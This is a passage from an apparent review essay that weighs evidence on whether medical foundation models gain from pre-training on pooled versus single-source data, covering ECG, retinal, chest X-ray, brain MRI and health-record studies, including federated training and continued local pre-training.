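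Outside researchers cannot repeat the pre-training in full, because most of the data are private and Khattak and colleagues cannot release the models. They do provide a small public example with ready-made embeddings for part of the Brazilian cohort and for PTB-XL, so others can check the heads but not the encoders.

### Other experiments with ECG pre-training data

Other ECG experiments vary the pre-training data while training the heads on labels from the target, and they mostly find small effects. In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) compared pre-training on 753,000 ECGs from the Boston part of the Harvard-Emory ECG Database with pre-training on 759,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV-ECG, which comes from the same Boston hospital that supplied data for CAPE. They pre-trained encoders with five objectives on each source and fine-tuned them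 on 11 tasks from other datasets. Across the 55 comparisons, AUROC was on average 0.0035 higher with MIMIC-IV-ECG. Two hospitals in one city are not a strong contrast, but the result suggests that the choice between similar sources matters little when models are trained on labels from each target.

Their results also allow a rough comparison between a single source and a pool. They pre-trained the same design once on the 753,000 Boston ECGs and once on 11 million ECGs from Boston, Emory University's hospitals in Atlanta, and Brazil. On the same 11 tasks, the pool raised the average AUROC by 0.003 with one objective and left it almost unchanged with two others. Al-Masud and Strodthoff write that more data continues to yield meaningful improvements up to 11 million samples, and the pre-training loss falls steadily. But the gains on these tasks are tiny for a corpus almost 15 times as large.

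They had also pre-trained an earlier version of their best model on the Boston ECGs alone, which allows a comparison between corpora closer in size. They describe the three-source corpus as only slightly larger, so most of the pool came from Boston. The pooled model's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.001 over 20 sets of labels, even though it had made ten passes through its data and the earlier model only two. The largest gain, 0.007, was on a test dataset from Emory, one of the two sources added to the pool. That could be because the added data resembled the test data, but a single difference of this size could also be chance.

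Another of their experiments more clearly supports the importance of resemblance between the pre-training and target data. They pre-trained encoders on the full pool, then continued pre-training on the target dataset's ECGs before fine-tuning. With the best objective, this improved 9 of the 11 tasks and raised the average AUROC by 0.006. A modest amount of unlabelled data from the target dataset improved performance more than adding ten million ECGs from elsewhere did, though the additional training may have contributed.

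The best objective, contrastive predictive coding, requires the encoder to pick out what comes next in a recording from among other moments of the same recording. All the negatives share the patient, machine and hospital, so the source shortcut cannot help. Single-cohort batches apply the same principle less strictly. Al-Masud and Strodthoff attribute the objective's success to a good fit between predicting the future and the sequential nature of ECGs. They did not test heads trained in one cohort on another, so their results do not show whether contrastive predictive coding would have avoided CAPE's failure.

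*OpenECG* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 1.2 million public ECGs and pre-trained models with and without each of six target datasets, using three objectives. Including the target always helped, by 0.1% to 4.4%. The six datasets together make up about 7% of the corpus, so removing one hardly changes its size, and the gains must come mainly from exposure to that source. Chapman, the largest of the six with 45,152 ECGs, gained no more than 0.2%. The largest gains were on a dataset of 32 patients, where chance could easily account for several points.

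Wan and colleagues conclude that diverse pre-training data significantly improve generalisation, but their experiment does not test this because it had no encoder pre-trained on a single source for comparison. SimCLR, a contrastive method, did benefit when its pre-training pool included the target data. If the heads were trained on the target's own labels, as the set-up suggests, this result is consistent with the first CAPE test, in which the source shortcut did no visible harm as long as labels were local.

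Comparisons of released ECG models cannot fill the gap. Like the released EEG models, these models differ in design as well as in data, and some were pre-trained on data used to test them. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) tested eight released ECG models on 26 tasks and found that results varied across clinical areas. ECG-JEPA, one of the strongest models in their study, had been pre-trained on several of the test datasets. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) addresses this problem with a rule that models should not have been pre-trained on any of the benchmark's test datasets.

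*PACE-ECG* (2026) tests the case missing from the CAPE table, a single-source encoder with a head from the same source. The model learned from pairs of ECGs taken from the same patient at neighbouring times, all at one Boston hospital. Heads trained there then predicted death and new heart failure after a heart attack in two outside cohorts, one in Boston and one in Atlanta. The comparison model, DeepECG-SSL, has about 41 times as many parameters. It comes from *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, which trained two models on more than a million ECGs and tested them in 11 external cohorts. PACE-ECG predicted heart failure modestly better than DeepECG-SSL in its home hospital and considerably better in both outside cohorts. An encoder from one hospital can therefore transfer well without local labels, at least within the United States and for these two outcomes. *PACE-ECG*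 did not pre-train the same model on pooled data, so it does not show whether adding other hospitals would have improved the result.

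## How far one large source can go: retinal photographs and other images

PACE-ECG, pre-trained at one Boston hospital, predicted heart failure well in two outside cohorts. If most single-source encoders transfer this well, pooling can add little. The best evidence on this comes from retinal photographs. Zhou and colleagues pre-trained one encoder on 904,170 photographs from London and another, in the same way, on 904,170 from Shanghai, then compared them in both cities and on public datasets. The two did about equally well in most tests, but the London encoder was weaker on young patients and the Shanghai encoder on old ones. Pooling the two cohorts might reduce both weaknesses.

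### Two retinal encoders with equal amounts of data

The two corpora contain the same number of photographs but probably different numbers of people. The London photographs come from a Moorfields Eye Hospital database of 353,157 patients. The Shanghai photographs come from a screening programme with 79,284 participants, so that corpus averages at least 11 photographs per person.

Zhou and colleagues pre-trained encoders on each corpus with two methods, a masked autoencoder and DINOv2. DINOv2 is a later version of DINO that also trains the student network to fill in masked patches. They then adapted the encoders by linear probing and by fine-tuning. In each city, the tasks were grading diabetic retinopathy, grading diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) and predicting a stroke within three years. They also tested the encoders on six public datasets of eye disease from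 India, France, South Korea, China and elsewhere. The labels used to adapt an encoder always came from the dataset it was tested on, and no test patient from either city had contributed to pre-training.

| Test data | Evaluations | No significant difference | London encoder better | Shanghai encoder better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| London | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Six public datasets | 24 | 18 | 3 | 3 |

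The encoders differed significantly in only 9 of 48 evaluations, and on the public datasets neither had an overall advantage. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two encoders are equal. Zhou and colleagues repeated the adaptation five times with different random seeds, but they pre-trained only one encoder per corpus and method, so their tests don't account for chance variation in pre-training.

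All three London wins were on stroke prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stroke risk appears as subtle changes in the blood vessels, which transfer less well than the obvious lesions of diabetic eye disease. For such tasks they recommend an encoder pre-trained on local data, if there is one. But by that reasoning the Shanghai encoder should have won on stroke in Shanghai, and it did not. The London corpus may also be better material for this task, because its patients are older and stroke is more than twice as common among them. A better corpus and a home advantage would add up in London and cancel out in Shanghai. (The paper gives the diagnosis codes for stroke in London as I23–I24, which stand for heart conditions in the international classification. This is probably a misprint for I63–I64.)

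The pre-training method could also reverse the result. On MESSIDOR2, a French dataset, the Shanghai encoder did better with the masked autoencoder and the London encoder did better with DINOv2. Zhou and colleagues used the encoders' own embeddings to measure how far each public dataset lay from the two corpora. MESSIDOR2 was closer to Shanghai according to the masked autoencoder and closer to London according to DINOv2, so the encoder trained on the nearer corpus did better in both cases. This pattern did not hold on other datasets. Even where it holds, it is of limited use for choosing partners, because someone must train an encoder before the distance can be measured.

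With the same amount of computing, DINOv2 gave better results than the masked autoencoder in both cities and on the public datasets, so the choice of method had a more consistent effect than the choice between London and Shanghai. Zhou and colleagues think DINOv2's advantage comes from its starting weights, which are taken from a general-purpose image model. Those weights were learned from a large and varied collection of ordinary photographs, so the encoder may need less variety in its medical data.

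The 2025 preprint of this study, *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models*, put more emphasis on home advantage than the published version, though most tasks in both showed none. According to the preprint's abstract, models did significantly better on data that matched their pre-training data in about one-third of tasks. In the published version, an encoder beat the other encoder on its own city's data in 3 of 24 evaluations (one in eight), and the abstract emphasises good generalisability. Changes to the tasks or statistics could explain the difference, since the published tests include a correction for making 24 comparisons.

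### Equal averages, different weaknesses

An encoder trained on both sources may beat two single-source encoders even if those two tie, as with hospitals A and C in the worked example, whose offsets cancelled out. The retinal results by age show a similar pattern. The last column of the table gives the Shanghai encoder's lead in AUROC for grading diabetic retinopathy in London patients with a linear head.

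| Age group | Share of London corpus | Share of Shanghai corpus | Lead of Shanghai encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% | +0.073 |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% | Close to zero |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% | −0.047 |

Each encoder did better on the age group that was more common in its own corpus. All the test photographs came from London, so differences between the two cities' cameras cannot easily explain why the ranking reverses with age. The gap remained even though the London corpus included about 13,600 photographs of people under 40 and the Shanghai corpus about 32,600 of people over 70, each enough for a respectable dataset on its own.

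Ethnicity and sex showed no such pattern. The Shanghai encoder, which was trained only on data from Chinese patients, scored 0.111 higher than the London one for macular oedema in White patients. That gap is larger than either age gap, so a single subgroup result means little here. The age effect is more convincing because it recurred across tasks and methods. It also has a plausible anatomical basis, since retinal blood vessels branched differently between age groups even when Zhou and colleagues looked only at Asian women.

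### Synthetic photographs as added variety

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a better mix of ages would help. They further trained Stable Diffusion XL, a general image generator, on 200,000 Shanghai photographs of people under 40. They used it to produce 300,000 synthetic photographs and added these to 604,170 real ones from London. The total was again 904,170, the same size as the London corpus. The share of photographs showing people under 40, real or synthetic, rose from 1.5% to about 34%.

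With DINOv2, the mixed corpus gave much the same overall results as London photographs alone. Significant differences appeared only in linear probing for macular oedema in London and for retinopathy on MESSIDOR2. Among young patients, the mixed corpus significantly improved the detection of retinopathy with both fine-tuning and linear probing. Replacing a third of the London photographs therefore did little harm overall and helped a group that was underrepresented in the original corpus. This is modest but direct evidence that variety helps, because the mixed corpus was no larger than the original.

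It is less clear that age was the cause. The generator learned from Shanghai photographs, so its images probably also reflect the city's cameras and patients. A mixture with synthetic photographs of older people from Shanghai would have separated these effects. Zhou and colleagues also did not pre-train on a mixture of real photographs from the two cities, which would test pooling most directly. That mixture might also give larger gains, because a generator can miss details in real photographs.

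A much larger project, Global RETFound, depends on the same technique. This planned successor to the retinal model RETFound will learn from more than 100 million photographs, over 100 times as many as either corpus above. *Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model* describes the plan. Hospitals with enough computing power will train an image generator on their own photographs and send only its weights to a central site, which will use them to make synthetic photographs. Other hospitals can send anonymised photographs directly. The consortium aims for data from more than 100 countries and, at the time of writing, had recruited over 100 study groups in more than 65 countries.

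The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced the launch in September 2025, before the model had been evaluated or released. The model does not seem to have been released by December 2026. The consortium plans to test it on real photographs from datasets excluded from pre-training, and to let researchers use it free for non-commercial work. The published plan does not mention a comparison with a single-source model of the same size, so the tests may not show how much the variety of sources contributes.

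### Chest X-rays

The choice of hospital can also matter little for chest X-rays when the amount of data is fixed. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) pre-trained the same small encoder separately on 100,000 images from each of four datasets. Two were chest X-ray datasets, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from a Boston hospital (MIMIC). The other two contained cross-sectional retinal scans and chest CT scans. Krones then fine-tuned every encoder on NIH labels and tested it on NIH patients and in three outside cohorts. The table gives the average AUROC for encoders that started from random weights and for one pre-trained only on ImageNet's ordinary photographs.

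| Pre-training images | NIH | Vietnam | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays | 0.818 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.736 |
| MIMIC chest X-rays | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.741 |
| Retinal scans | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.721 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.718 |
| Ordinary photographs only | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |

The kind of image mattered much more than the hospital. Pre-training on NIH's own X-rays gave no advantage at NIH over pre-training on X-rays from Boston. The Boston encoder did slightly better in all three cohorts outside NIH. This may be a small benefit of variety, because that model had seen two hospitals, one in pre-training and one in fine-tuning. But its largest lead, 0.016 in Vietnam, is about the size of the variation between fine-tuning runs. When the encoders started from ImageNet weights instead, the NIH version did slightly better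 at NIH and in Spain. Krones concludes that no pre-training dataset is best everywhere. The study puts a limit on how much pre-training on a hospital's own images could help there, but it doesn't measure the effect of pooling, because no encoder was pre-trained on a mixture of hospitals.

In *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained their model, CheXFound, on three increasingly large pools: 207,000 X-rays from MIMIC, 744,000 from five datasets, and just over a million from 13. The next table shows how much AUROC, multiplied by 100, rose between the smallest and largest pools and, for comparison, how much it rose when the images were 512 pixels across instead of 224.

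| Test dataset | Test images | Gain from the larger pool | Gain from sharper images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-LT 24 (from MIMIC) | 51,775 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| CheXpert | 518 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Shenzhen | 134 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Montgomery | 28 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| JSRT | 50 | 30.7 | 35.8 |

Shenzhen, Montgomery and JSRT supplied labels for the head but no data for pre-training. The gains on Montgomery and JSRT look large but were measured on only 28 and 50 test images. The gain on Shenzhen was almost the same as on MIMIC's own patients. If variety were the main benefit, the gain should be clearly larger outside MIMIC than within it. In the sleep experiment, data from other cohorts stopped helping patients from the original cohort once that cohort was large enough. Here such data still helped, probably because 207,000 images were too few for an encoder of this size. The corpus grew almost fivefold as the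 number of datasets rose from 1 to 13, so the results do not separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, but they do show that sharper images helped about as much as the two combined.

In another experiment, most of the gain from a larger pool disappeared. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) introduced RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on 838,000 X-rays from several sources, and compared it with a control version trained on 197,000 images from MIMIC alone. A language model then learned from MIMIC reports to write radiology reports based on each encoder's output. One score rates from 0 to 100 whether the reports mention the right findings. The larger pool raised this score from 31.5 to 31.9 on MIMIC and from 23.8 to 25.5 on IU-Xray, an outside dataset that contributed neither images nor reports to the training.

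The gain was larger outside MIMIC, as one would expect if variety helped, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. On IU-Xray, the other three measures of report quality changed by 0.3 points or less, and one of them fell. Both versions started from DINOv2 weights trained on 142 million ordinary images. CheXFound's encoders may have had more to gain from extra X-rays because Yang and colleagues trained them from scratch at the lowest resolution.

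### Brain scans from one health system

The largest single-source test outside eye imaging uses brain MRI. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pre-trained Neuro-JEPA on 1.55 million scans of 282,693 patients from one health system, NYU Langone in New York. The method hides parts of a scan and trains the network to predict the embedding of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. Huang and colleagues tested the model on new NYU patients, data from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and 12 public datasets, using labels from each.

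Neuro-JEPA did best on average in every setting. A rival model, BrainIAC, was trained on 48,965 scans that Huang and colleagues describe as diverse. On OpenBHB, a public collection from 71 scanning sites, Neuro-JEPA predicted age with an average error of 2.8 years, compared with 5.4 for BrainIAC. An encoder pre-trained on one health system's scans can therefore work across many scanners, given labels from them. But Neuro-JEPA was trained on 32 times as many scans as BrainIAC and has a different design, so the comparison does not show that variety is unimportant.

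Another rival, NeuroVFM, also comes from a single health system, at the University of Michigan. Neuro-JEPA's lead over NeuroVFM was much larger at NYU than in Boston, which Huang and colleagues see as a sign of the limits of pre-training on one system. On individual types of scan, Neuro-JEPA's AUROC was at least 5.3% higher than every rival's on patients from NYU's main hospitals, but only 1.6% higher than the closest rival's in Boston.

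Their explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the results on the public datasets, which also come from outside NYU and where the lead over every rival was at least 4.4%. The Boston tasks also used labels from radiology reports rather than from diagnosis codes and medication records, and NeuroVFM was the only model that Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune in full. Comparing two models, each trained on data from a single health system, can show whether a model does better on its own system's data, but it cannot show the effect of pooling.

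A few tests came closer to using a finished model at a new hospital. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Neuro-JEPA on one cohort and applied it to another without further training. Most results held up, including those for Alzheimer's disease between two US research collections, both absent from pre-training. For bleeding in the brain, they trained on Boston labels and tested at NYU. That result is weaker evidence about unseen cohorts because pre-training had included scans from other NYU patients.

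More scans from the same system helped only a little. AUROC rose by 1.3% as the share of the corpus used for pre-training grew from 10% to 100%, while a single design change, sending different parts of a scan through different sub-networks, added 3.9%. Performance fell when Huang and colleagues put 25,000 poor-quality scans back into a 30% sample of the corpus, so the variety that motion blur and missing tissue add to a corpus does not help.

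Comparisons with models pre-trained on pooled brain MRI datasets need care, because the pool may include the test cohorts. *BrainDINO* (2026), for example, pre-trains on about 51,000 scans from 20 public datasets, including ABIDE and PPMI, two of the datasets that Huang and colleagues use for testing. On these two, BrainDINO would have been pre-trained on other patients from the test cohort, and Neuro-JEPA would not.

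*Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) compares training on one dataset with training on four merged ones. Merging lowered the overall error, and larger training sets also lowered the error on outside data. But the merged set was larger than any of its parts and always included the dataset being tested. One of the four datasets, OpenBHB, was already a pool of ten cohorts.

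### What counts as one source

As the OpenBHB case shows, "source" can mean a scanner, a hospital, a health system or a published dataset. The X-ray collection used in *SemEnrich* has one name but combines images taken with different equipment and protocols at many sites. NYU's archive covers 16 years of scans. Moorfields used several imaging devices from two manufacturers, and fewer than half of the photographs in its corpus came from patients recorded as White. Single-source encoders may transfer well partly because sources like these already contain much of the variation that pooling is supposed to add.

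The benchmark *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* pooled three sets of abdominal images from the same collection of CT scans, which added viewpoints but no new hospitals. Encoders trained on all three sets averaged 72.1% accuracy on eight unrelated datasets, compared with 70.1% to 71.0% for encoders trained on one set. Much of that gain came from one of the eight, a dataset of blood cells.

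The Shanghai corpus matched the more mixed London corpus on the public datasets, although all its patients were Chinese and its photographs came mainly from two camera models by one manufacturer. For retinal photographs, covering the ages of the patients the model will be used for seems to matter more than including many cameras or ethnic groups. A single hospital may be unable to cover those ages, even with more photographs. Only 1.5% of the Moorfields photographs came from people under 40, and a larger random sample from the same hospital would have had about the same proportion.

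## Pre-training on health records from several hospitals

A model trained on one hospital's records may be unable to process much of another's because the two use different codes for the same events, whereas an encoder trained on London photographs can at least take a photograph from Shanghai as input. Developers who want to pool records must first translate them into a common form, which loses some information. When researchers did this for three American health systems, pooling slightly improved predictions at each.

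### From a patient's record to a sequence of codes

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) turn each hospital stay into a sequence of tokens and train a network to predict the next token, as in Comet. The sequence opens with the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity and type of admission. A transfer out of the emergency department then adds one token, an order for an albumin test adds another, and the result adds a third when it arrives. To turn numeric results into tokens, the program divides all the values of a test in the training data into ten equal groups, so a poor oxygen reading might become "arterial oxygen saturation, lowest tenth". The full vocabulary has 1,344 tokens.

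Health records from different hospitals differ, to begin with, in their codes and units. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, note that paracetamol may have a single code in American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. Severe anaemia is a haemoglobin level below 70 grams per litre, or 7 grams per decilitre, so a program that ignored units could treat identical blood samples as very different.

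Hospitals also differ in how much staff record and in how ill their patients are. Across the hospitals in *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the number of diagnoses per admission ranges from 5.4 to 19.1, the number of medications from 3.2 to 13.1, and mortality from 0.4% to 4.2%. A long list of diagnoses may reflect a sicker patient or more thorough record-keeping, and researchers cannot tell which from the codes alone.

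These charting habits affect how much each hospital contributes to a pool. The University of Chicago supplied 18% of the patients in Burkhart and colleagues' data but 28% of the tokens, because its records are detailed. A Boston hospital supplied 28% of the patients but only 22% of the tokens. Each hospital's influence on training depends on its share of tokens, so Chicago had more influence than the Boston hospital despite having fewer patients. These shares correspond to the weights α in the multi-source bound, so charting habits affected those weights.

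Developers can change how much each patient contributes to pre-training. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) did this through how they sampled the training data. They also stopped the model from using one patient's events to predict another's. These changes improved predictions on several datasets, but the researchers trained a separate model on each, so it is unknown how the changes would affect a model trained on a mixture of hospitals.

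### Harmonisation and what it loses

Harmonisation means translating records into a shared format. The most widely used format, OMOP, gives each diagnosis, drug and test a standard code. Experts can write the translations by hand, but large projects now automate part of the work. To combine records from Taiwan and the United States, Sun and colleagues used official conversion tables where available. They then asked a language model to match the remaining codes, discarded its low-confidence answers and tried matching by similar wording. They left codes that still had no match unchanged, so the medical model could not connect them with anything in the other country's records.

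A model pre-trained at one hospital may lack tokens for many events in another hospital's records, even when both hospitals' records are in the same format. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and applied it to MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Both sets of records were already in OMOP format, but the model had to drop 69% of the Boston events. Its tokens combine a test or drug with further details, such as the range of the result, and it had no token for combinations that never occurred in the Toronto training data.

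The Toronto model lost many of the Boston events, but with heads trained on Boston labels it still had an average AUROC of 0.810 over 36 tasks, compared with 0.848 for a model pre-trained in Boston. A second Toronto model, PORTER, used a text encoder to turn the written description of each event into numbers, so it could process every Boston event. It scored 0.823, closing about a third of the gap. Much of the remaining gap is probably because one hospital treats children and the other treats adults.

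Harmonisation also merges codes that a hospital keeps separate. The Toronto hospital's own system has 105,551 clinical concepts, compared with 15,516 in its OMOP version. The lost detail did no visible harm, as a model pre-trained on the OMOP version averaged 0.884 on 74 Toronto tasks, while one pre-trained on the hospital's own terms averaged 0.873. Merging near-duplicates may help by giving the model more examples of each concept.

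Translation cannot remove differences in how hospitals treat patients. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) pre-trained encoders on Taiwanese records and adapted them with a few labels from Stanford. The encoders transferred well for new cases of heart attack, pancreatic cancer and lupus, but admission to intensive care and readmission to hospital seemed to depend more on local practice. This may be because the biology of a disease is much the same everywhere, while the decision to admit someone also depends on local rules and free beds. The study used a separate encoder for each outcome, so it is only indirect evidence about general-purpose encoders.

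### Three health systems and twelve tasks

Burkhart and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct test of pooling health records. It covers 122,251 adults who entered intensive care within a day of admission: 22,000 at the University of Chicago, about 65,800 at Northwestern Medicine, also in Chicago, and 34,495 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Clinical experts had translated all three datasets into CLIF, a common format for intensive care data. The vocabulary and the cut-offs for numerical values came from the Boston data alone, so each token had the same meaning in all three datasets.

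The researchers pre-trained the same 77-million-parameter network separately on records from each of three hospitals, and on all three sets combined. They computed an embedding from the first 24 hours of each stay and used it to predict 12 later events, including death, mechanical ventilation and very low blood pressure. The prediction heads seem to have been trained on labels from the hospital being tested. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 tasks. Rows for pre-training on another hospital average the results from the two possible hospitals, and the federated row is explained below.

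| Passes through the data | Pre-training data | University of Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One other hospital | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| One | Same hospital | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| One | All three, pooled | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |
| One | All three, federated | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Five | One other hospital | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| Five | Same hospital | 0.801 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
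| Five | All three, pooled | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.824 |

Pooled pre-training scored higher than local pre-training in all six comparisons. The average difference was 0.013 after one pass and 0.006 after five, while the confidence interval for each score is about ±0.01. The pool held two to almost five times as many tokens as each hospital's own data, so even this small difference could come from the amount of data rather than its variety.

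Training for longer on local records helped more than adding other hospitals. The comparison is fairest for Boston, where five passes through the local records involve about 232 million tokens, close to the 214 million in one pass through the pool. The five local passes gave an AUROC of 0.821, and the pool gave 0.808. The five-pass models also used a different time encoding and were trained with noise added to their inputs, which may account for some of the difference.

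Sun and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When data were limited, adding translated records from the other country improved their model more than repeating records from a single system. Their comparison holds the total number of tokens fixed, but the mixed corpus contains more distinct records. It therefore shows that new data can be better than repeated data, but not that the new data must come from another country.

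Chance can also strongly affect averages over 12 tasks. After one pass, pooling raised the University of Chicago's average by 0.020, and more than a third of that gain came from one task, predicting dangerously low sodium. Only about 0.2% of patients developed this after the first day, which would be about nine cases in the hospital's test set. After five passes, pooling made the same prediction worse.

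The pooled model was trained on records from all three hospitals, so none of them was an unseen cohort. To test the approach on an unseen hospital, Burkhart and colleagues also trained models on two hospitals at a time, using the federated method described below, and tested each at the third. These models generally beat a local model when the third hospital had few records of its own, but local models became competitive once they had roughly 3,000 stays to train on, so a hospital with a modest archive might gain little from an outside pool. The experiment did not compare the two-hospital models with a model trained on the same amount of data from just one of the two.

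Burkhart and colleagues emphasise how well their models transfer between hospitals. Replacing a local encoder with one from another hospital lowered AUROC by 0.025, while the same swap lowered it by 0.079 for LightGBM, a conventional method that learns directly from labels. If the encoders' prediction heads were trained on local labels, the comparison gives the encoders an unfair advantage, because a LightGBM model from another hospital was trained without local labels.

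### Sharing weights instead of records

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from putting their records in one place. Federated training avoids this by moving the model instead. In federated averaging, the standard method, a central server sends the same network to every hospital, and each hospital trains its copy on its own records. The server collects the new weights and averages them:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

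Here wₖ is the set of weights from hospital k, and nₖ/n is usually that hospital's share of the data. The server sends the average back to the hospitals for the next round, and patient records stay at each hospital throughout.

Burkhart and colleagues tried this over ten rounds, with every hospital training on a tenth of its data in each round. Plain averaging gave AUROCs 0.011 to 0.024 lower than training on the pooled records. With momentum, which carries over part of the previous round's change, AUROCs were 0.010 to 0.019 lower. With FedAdam, which adjusts the size of each update on the server, they were at least 0.13 lower at every hospital, so the choice of algorithm can matter far more than the choice between federated and pooled training.

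The paper concludes that federated training preserves most of the performance of pooled training. This is true of the scores, but it overstates the benefit. Pooled pre-training scored 0.013 higher than local pre-training on average, and federated training with momentum scored 0.016 lower than pooled. Federated training was therefore no better overall than local pre-training at each hospital, with differences of +0.001, −0.002 and −0.008.

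More frequent communication did not eliminate the loss. With plain averaging, the mean AUROC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and 0.781 with ten, then stayed at 0.781 with 50. Part of the loss may arise because the hospitals train in parallel, so the shared model goes through fewer successive updates than one trained on the whole pool. Longer federated training might recover some of the loss, since all the federated models made one pass through the data and the other models improved considerably with five. Needing few rounds helps hospitals, because every round requires all of them to exchange weights with the server.

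### Adapting one health system's model elsewhere

A hospital can also continue pre-training an existing model on local records, still without task labels. Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with a model pre-trained on 2.57 million Stanford patients. They adapted it to the Toronto children's hospital and to MIMIC-IV, and trained linear heads on local labels for eight tasks, such as predicting death, a long stay or a low platelet count. The table shows the average AUROC in Toronto.

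| Model tested in Toronto | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on local labels | 0.855 |
| Boston model, unchanged | 0.851 |
| Boston model, further pre-trained in Toronto | 0.886 |
| Stanford model, unchanged | 0.880 |
| Stanford model, further pre-trained in Toronto | 0.901 |
| Model pre-trained from scratch in Toronto | 0.899 |

Continued pre-training raised the Stanford model's AUROC by 0.021 in Toronto and by 0.020 in Boston (from 0.828 to 0.848). At each hospital, the model was significantly better than the conventional one only after this extra training. It improved even though its vocabulary lacked many local codes. The Stanford model processed 51% fewer events than the locally pre-trained model in Toronto and 31% fewer in Boston.

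In Toronto, the adapted Stanford model did about as well as one pre-trained there from scratch on up to 1.6 million patients. The main benefit was that it needed less data and computing. Continued pre-training on 10% of the Toronto patients (roughly 160,000) or 40% of the Boston patients (roughly 116,000) gave results that did not differ significantly from those of a model pre-trained from scratch on all the patients at that site. Training also finished 70% faster in Toronto and 58% faster in Boston. With only 128 labelled examples per task, the adapted model matched the conventional model trained on every available label.

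Guo and colleagues suggest that the Stanford model adapts better than the Boston one because its training data come from a larger and more diverse population. It was trained on about nine times as many patients, so size alone could explain the difference. The Stanford data also include a children's hospital, whereas the Boston model was trained only on patients who came through intensive care or the emergency department. In a test at a children's hospital, the Stanford model's advantage could be explained equally well by its training patients being more like the test patients.

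### Intensive-care models pre-trained on many datasets

Larger pools might help where three hospitals did not. The 2025 version of *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues) introduced ICareFM, which learns to predict when events will happen from intensive-care monitor and laboratory measurements. The paper used data from 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China, and reported better results than conventional models in tests that included unseen hospitals.

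A later evaluation took place at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus, a hospital in Stuttgart. CAIM (2026), a medical AI centre in Vienna, describes it in the announcement of a talk by Moritz Fuchs, one of the model's developers. The team harmonised the hospital's records with 15 other datasets, covering more than 1.1 million stays in total. They then measured "local patient equivalence", the number of labelled local patients needed to train a hospital-specific model that performs as well as ICareFM.

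After adaptation, ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays, whereas Burkhart and colleagues found that local models became competitive with an outside model after about 3,000. ICareFM's pre-training collection is about nine times larger than theirs, which may partly explain the better result. However, ICareFM had been adapted, unlike the two-hospital model. The Stuttgart comparison also combines the effects of pooling, a new training objective and adaptation.

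A smaller project suggests that outside data help most when local data are scarce. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) pre-trained a model on several pooled intensive-care datasets and fine-tuned it to predict death in a dataset outside the pool. The model beat those trained only on the target's labels, mainly when fewer than 5,000 stays were available for training. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) found a similar pattern for models trained directly on labels, which came close to local models only once the target's full training set was available.

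Sun and colleagues report a more favourable result for pooling at a new site. Their model, pre-trained on records from Taiwan and several US states, predicted new diagnoses at Stanford from a few labelled examples better than the model Guo and colleagues had borrowed, which was pre-trained on millions of patients at Stanford itself. But Sun and colleagues pre-trained on records from about 4.6 million patients and built models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, while the Stanford model had 141 million parameters. They also chose tasks about the onset of disease, the kind that seems to transfer best.

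### Pooling or continued local pre-training

A hospital with a large archive gains little from pooling or continued pre-training compared with pre-training from scratch on its own records. Continued pre-training of the Stanford model added 0.002 in Toronto, and pooling added an average of 0.006 in the five-pass experiment. These figures come from different hospitals and tasks, and both are too small to determine which approach such a hospital should choose.

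Continued pre-training is the more practical option. The hospital needs a copy of the model and a translation of its own codes, and it can start without waiting for partners to agree on a format or send anything. But it must also have the staff and computers to do the training, and it inherits the original model's vocabulary. Federated training also keeps records at home, but in Burkhart and colleagues' experiment it required more coordination than working alone and gave no better results.

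Pooling could matter more when building the base model that other hospitals adapt. Before adaptation, the Stanford model led the Boston one in Toronto by 0.029. After both had continued pre-training on Toronto records, the lead was 0.015, so local training closed about half the gap. If the same holds for pooled models, adaptation would reduce the advantage from pooling but not eliminate it. The advantage would be largest at hospitals with too few records for much further training, such as a small unit with a few hundred stays a year.

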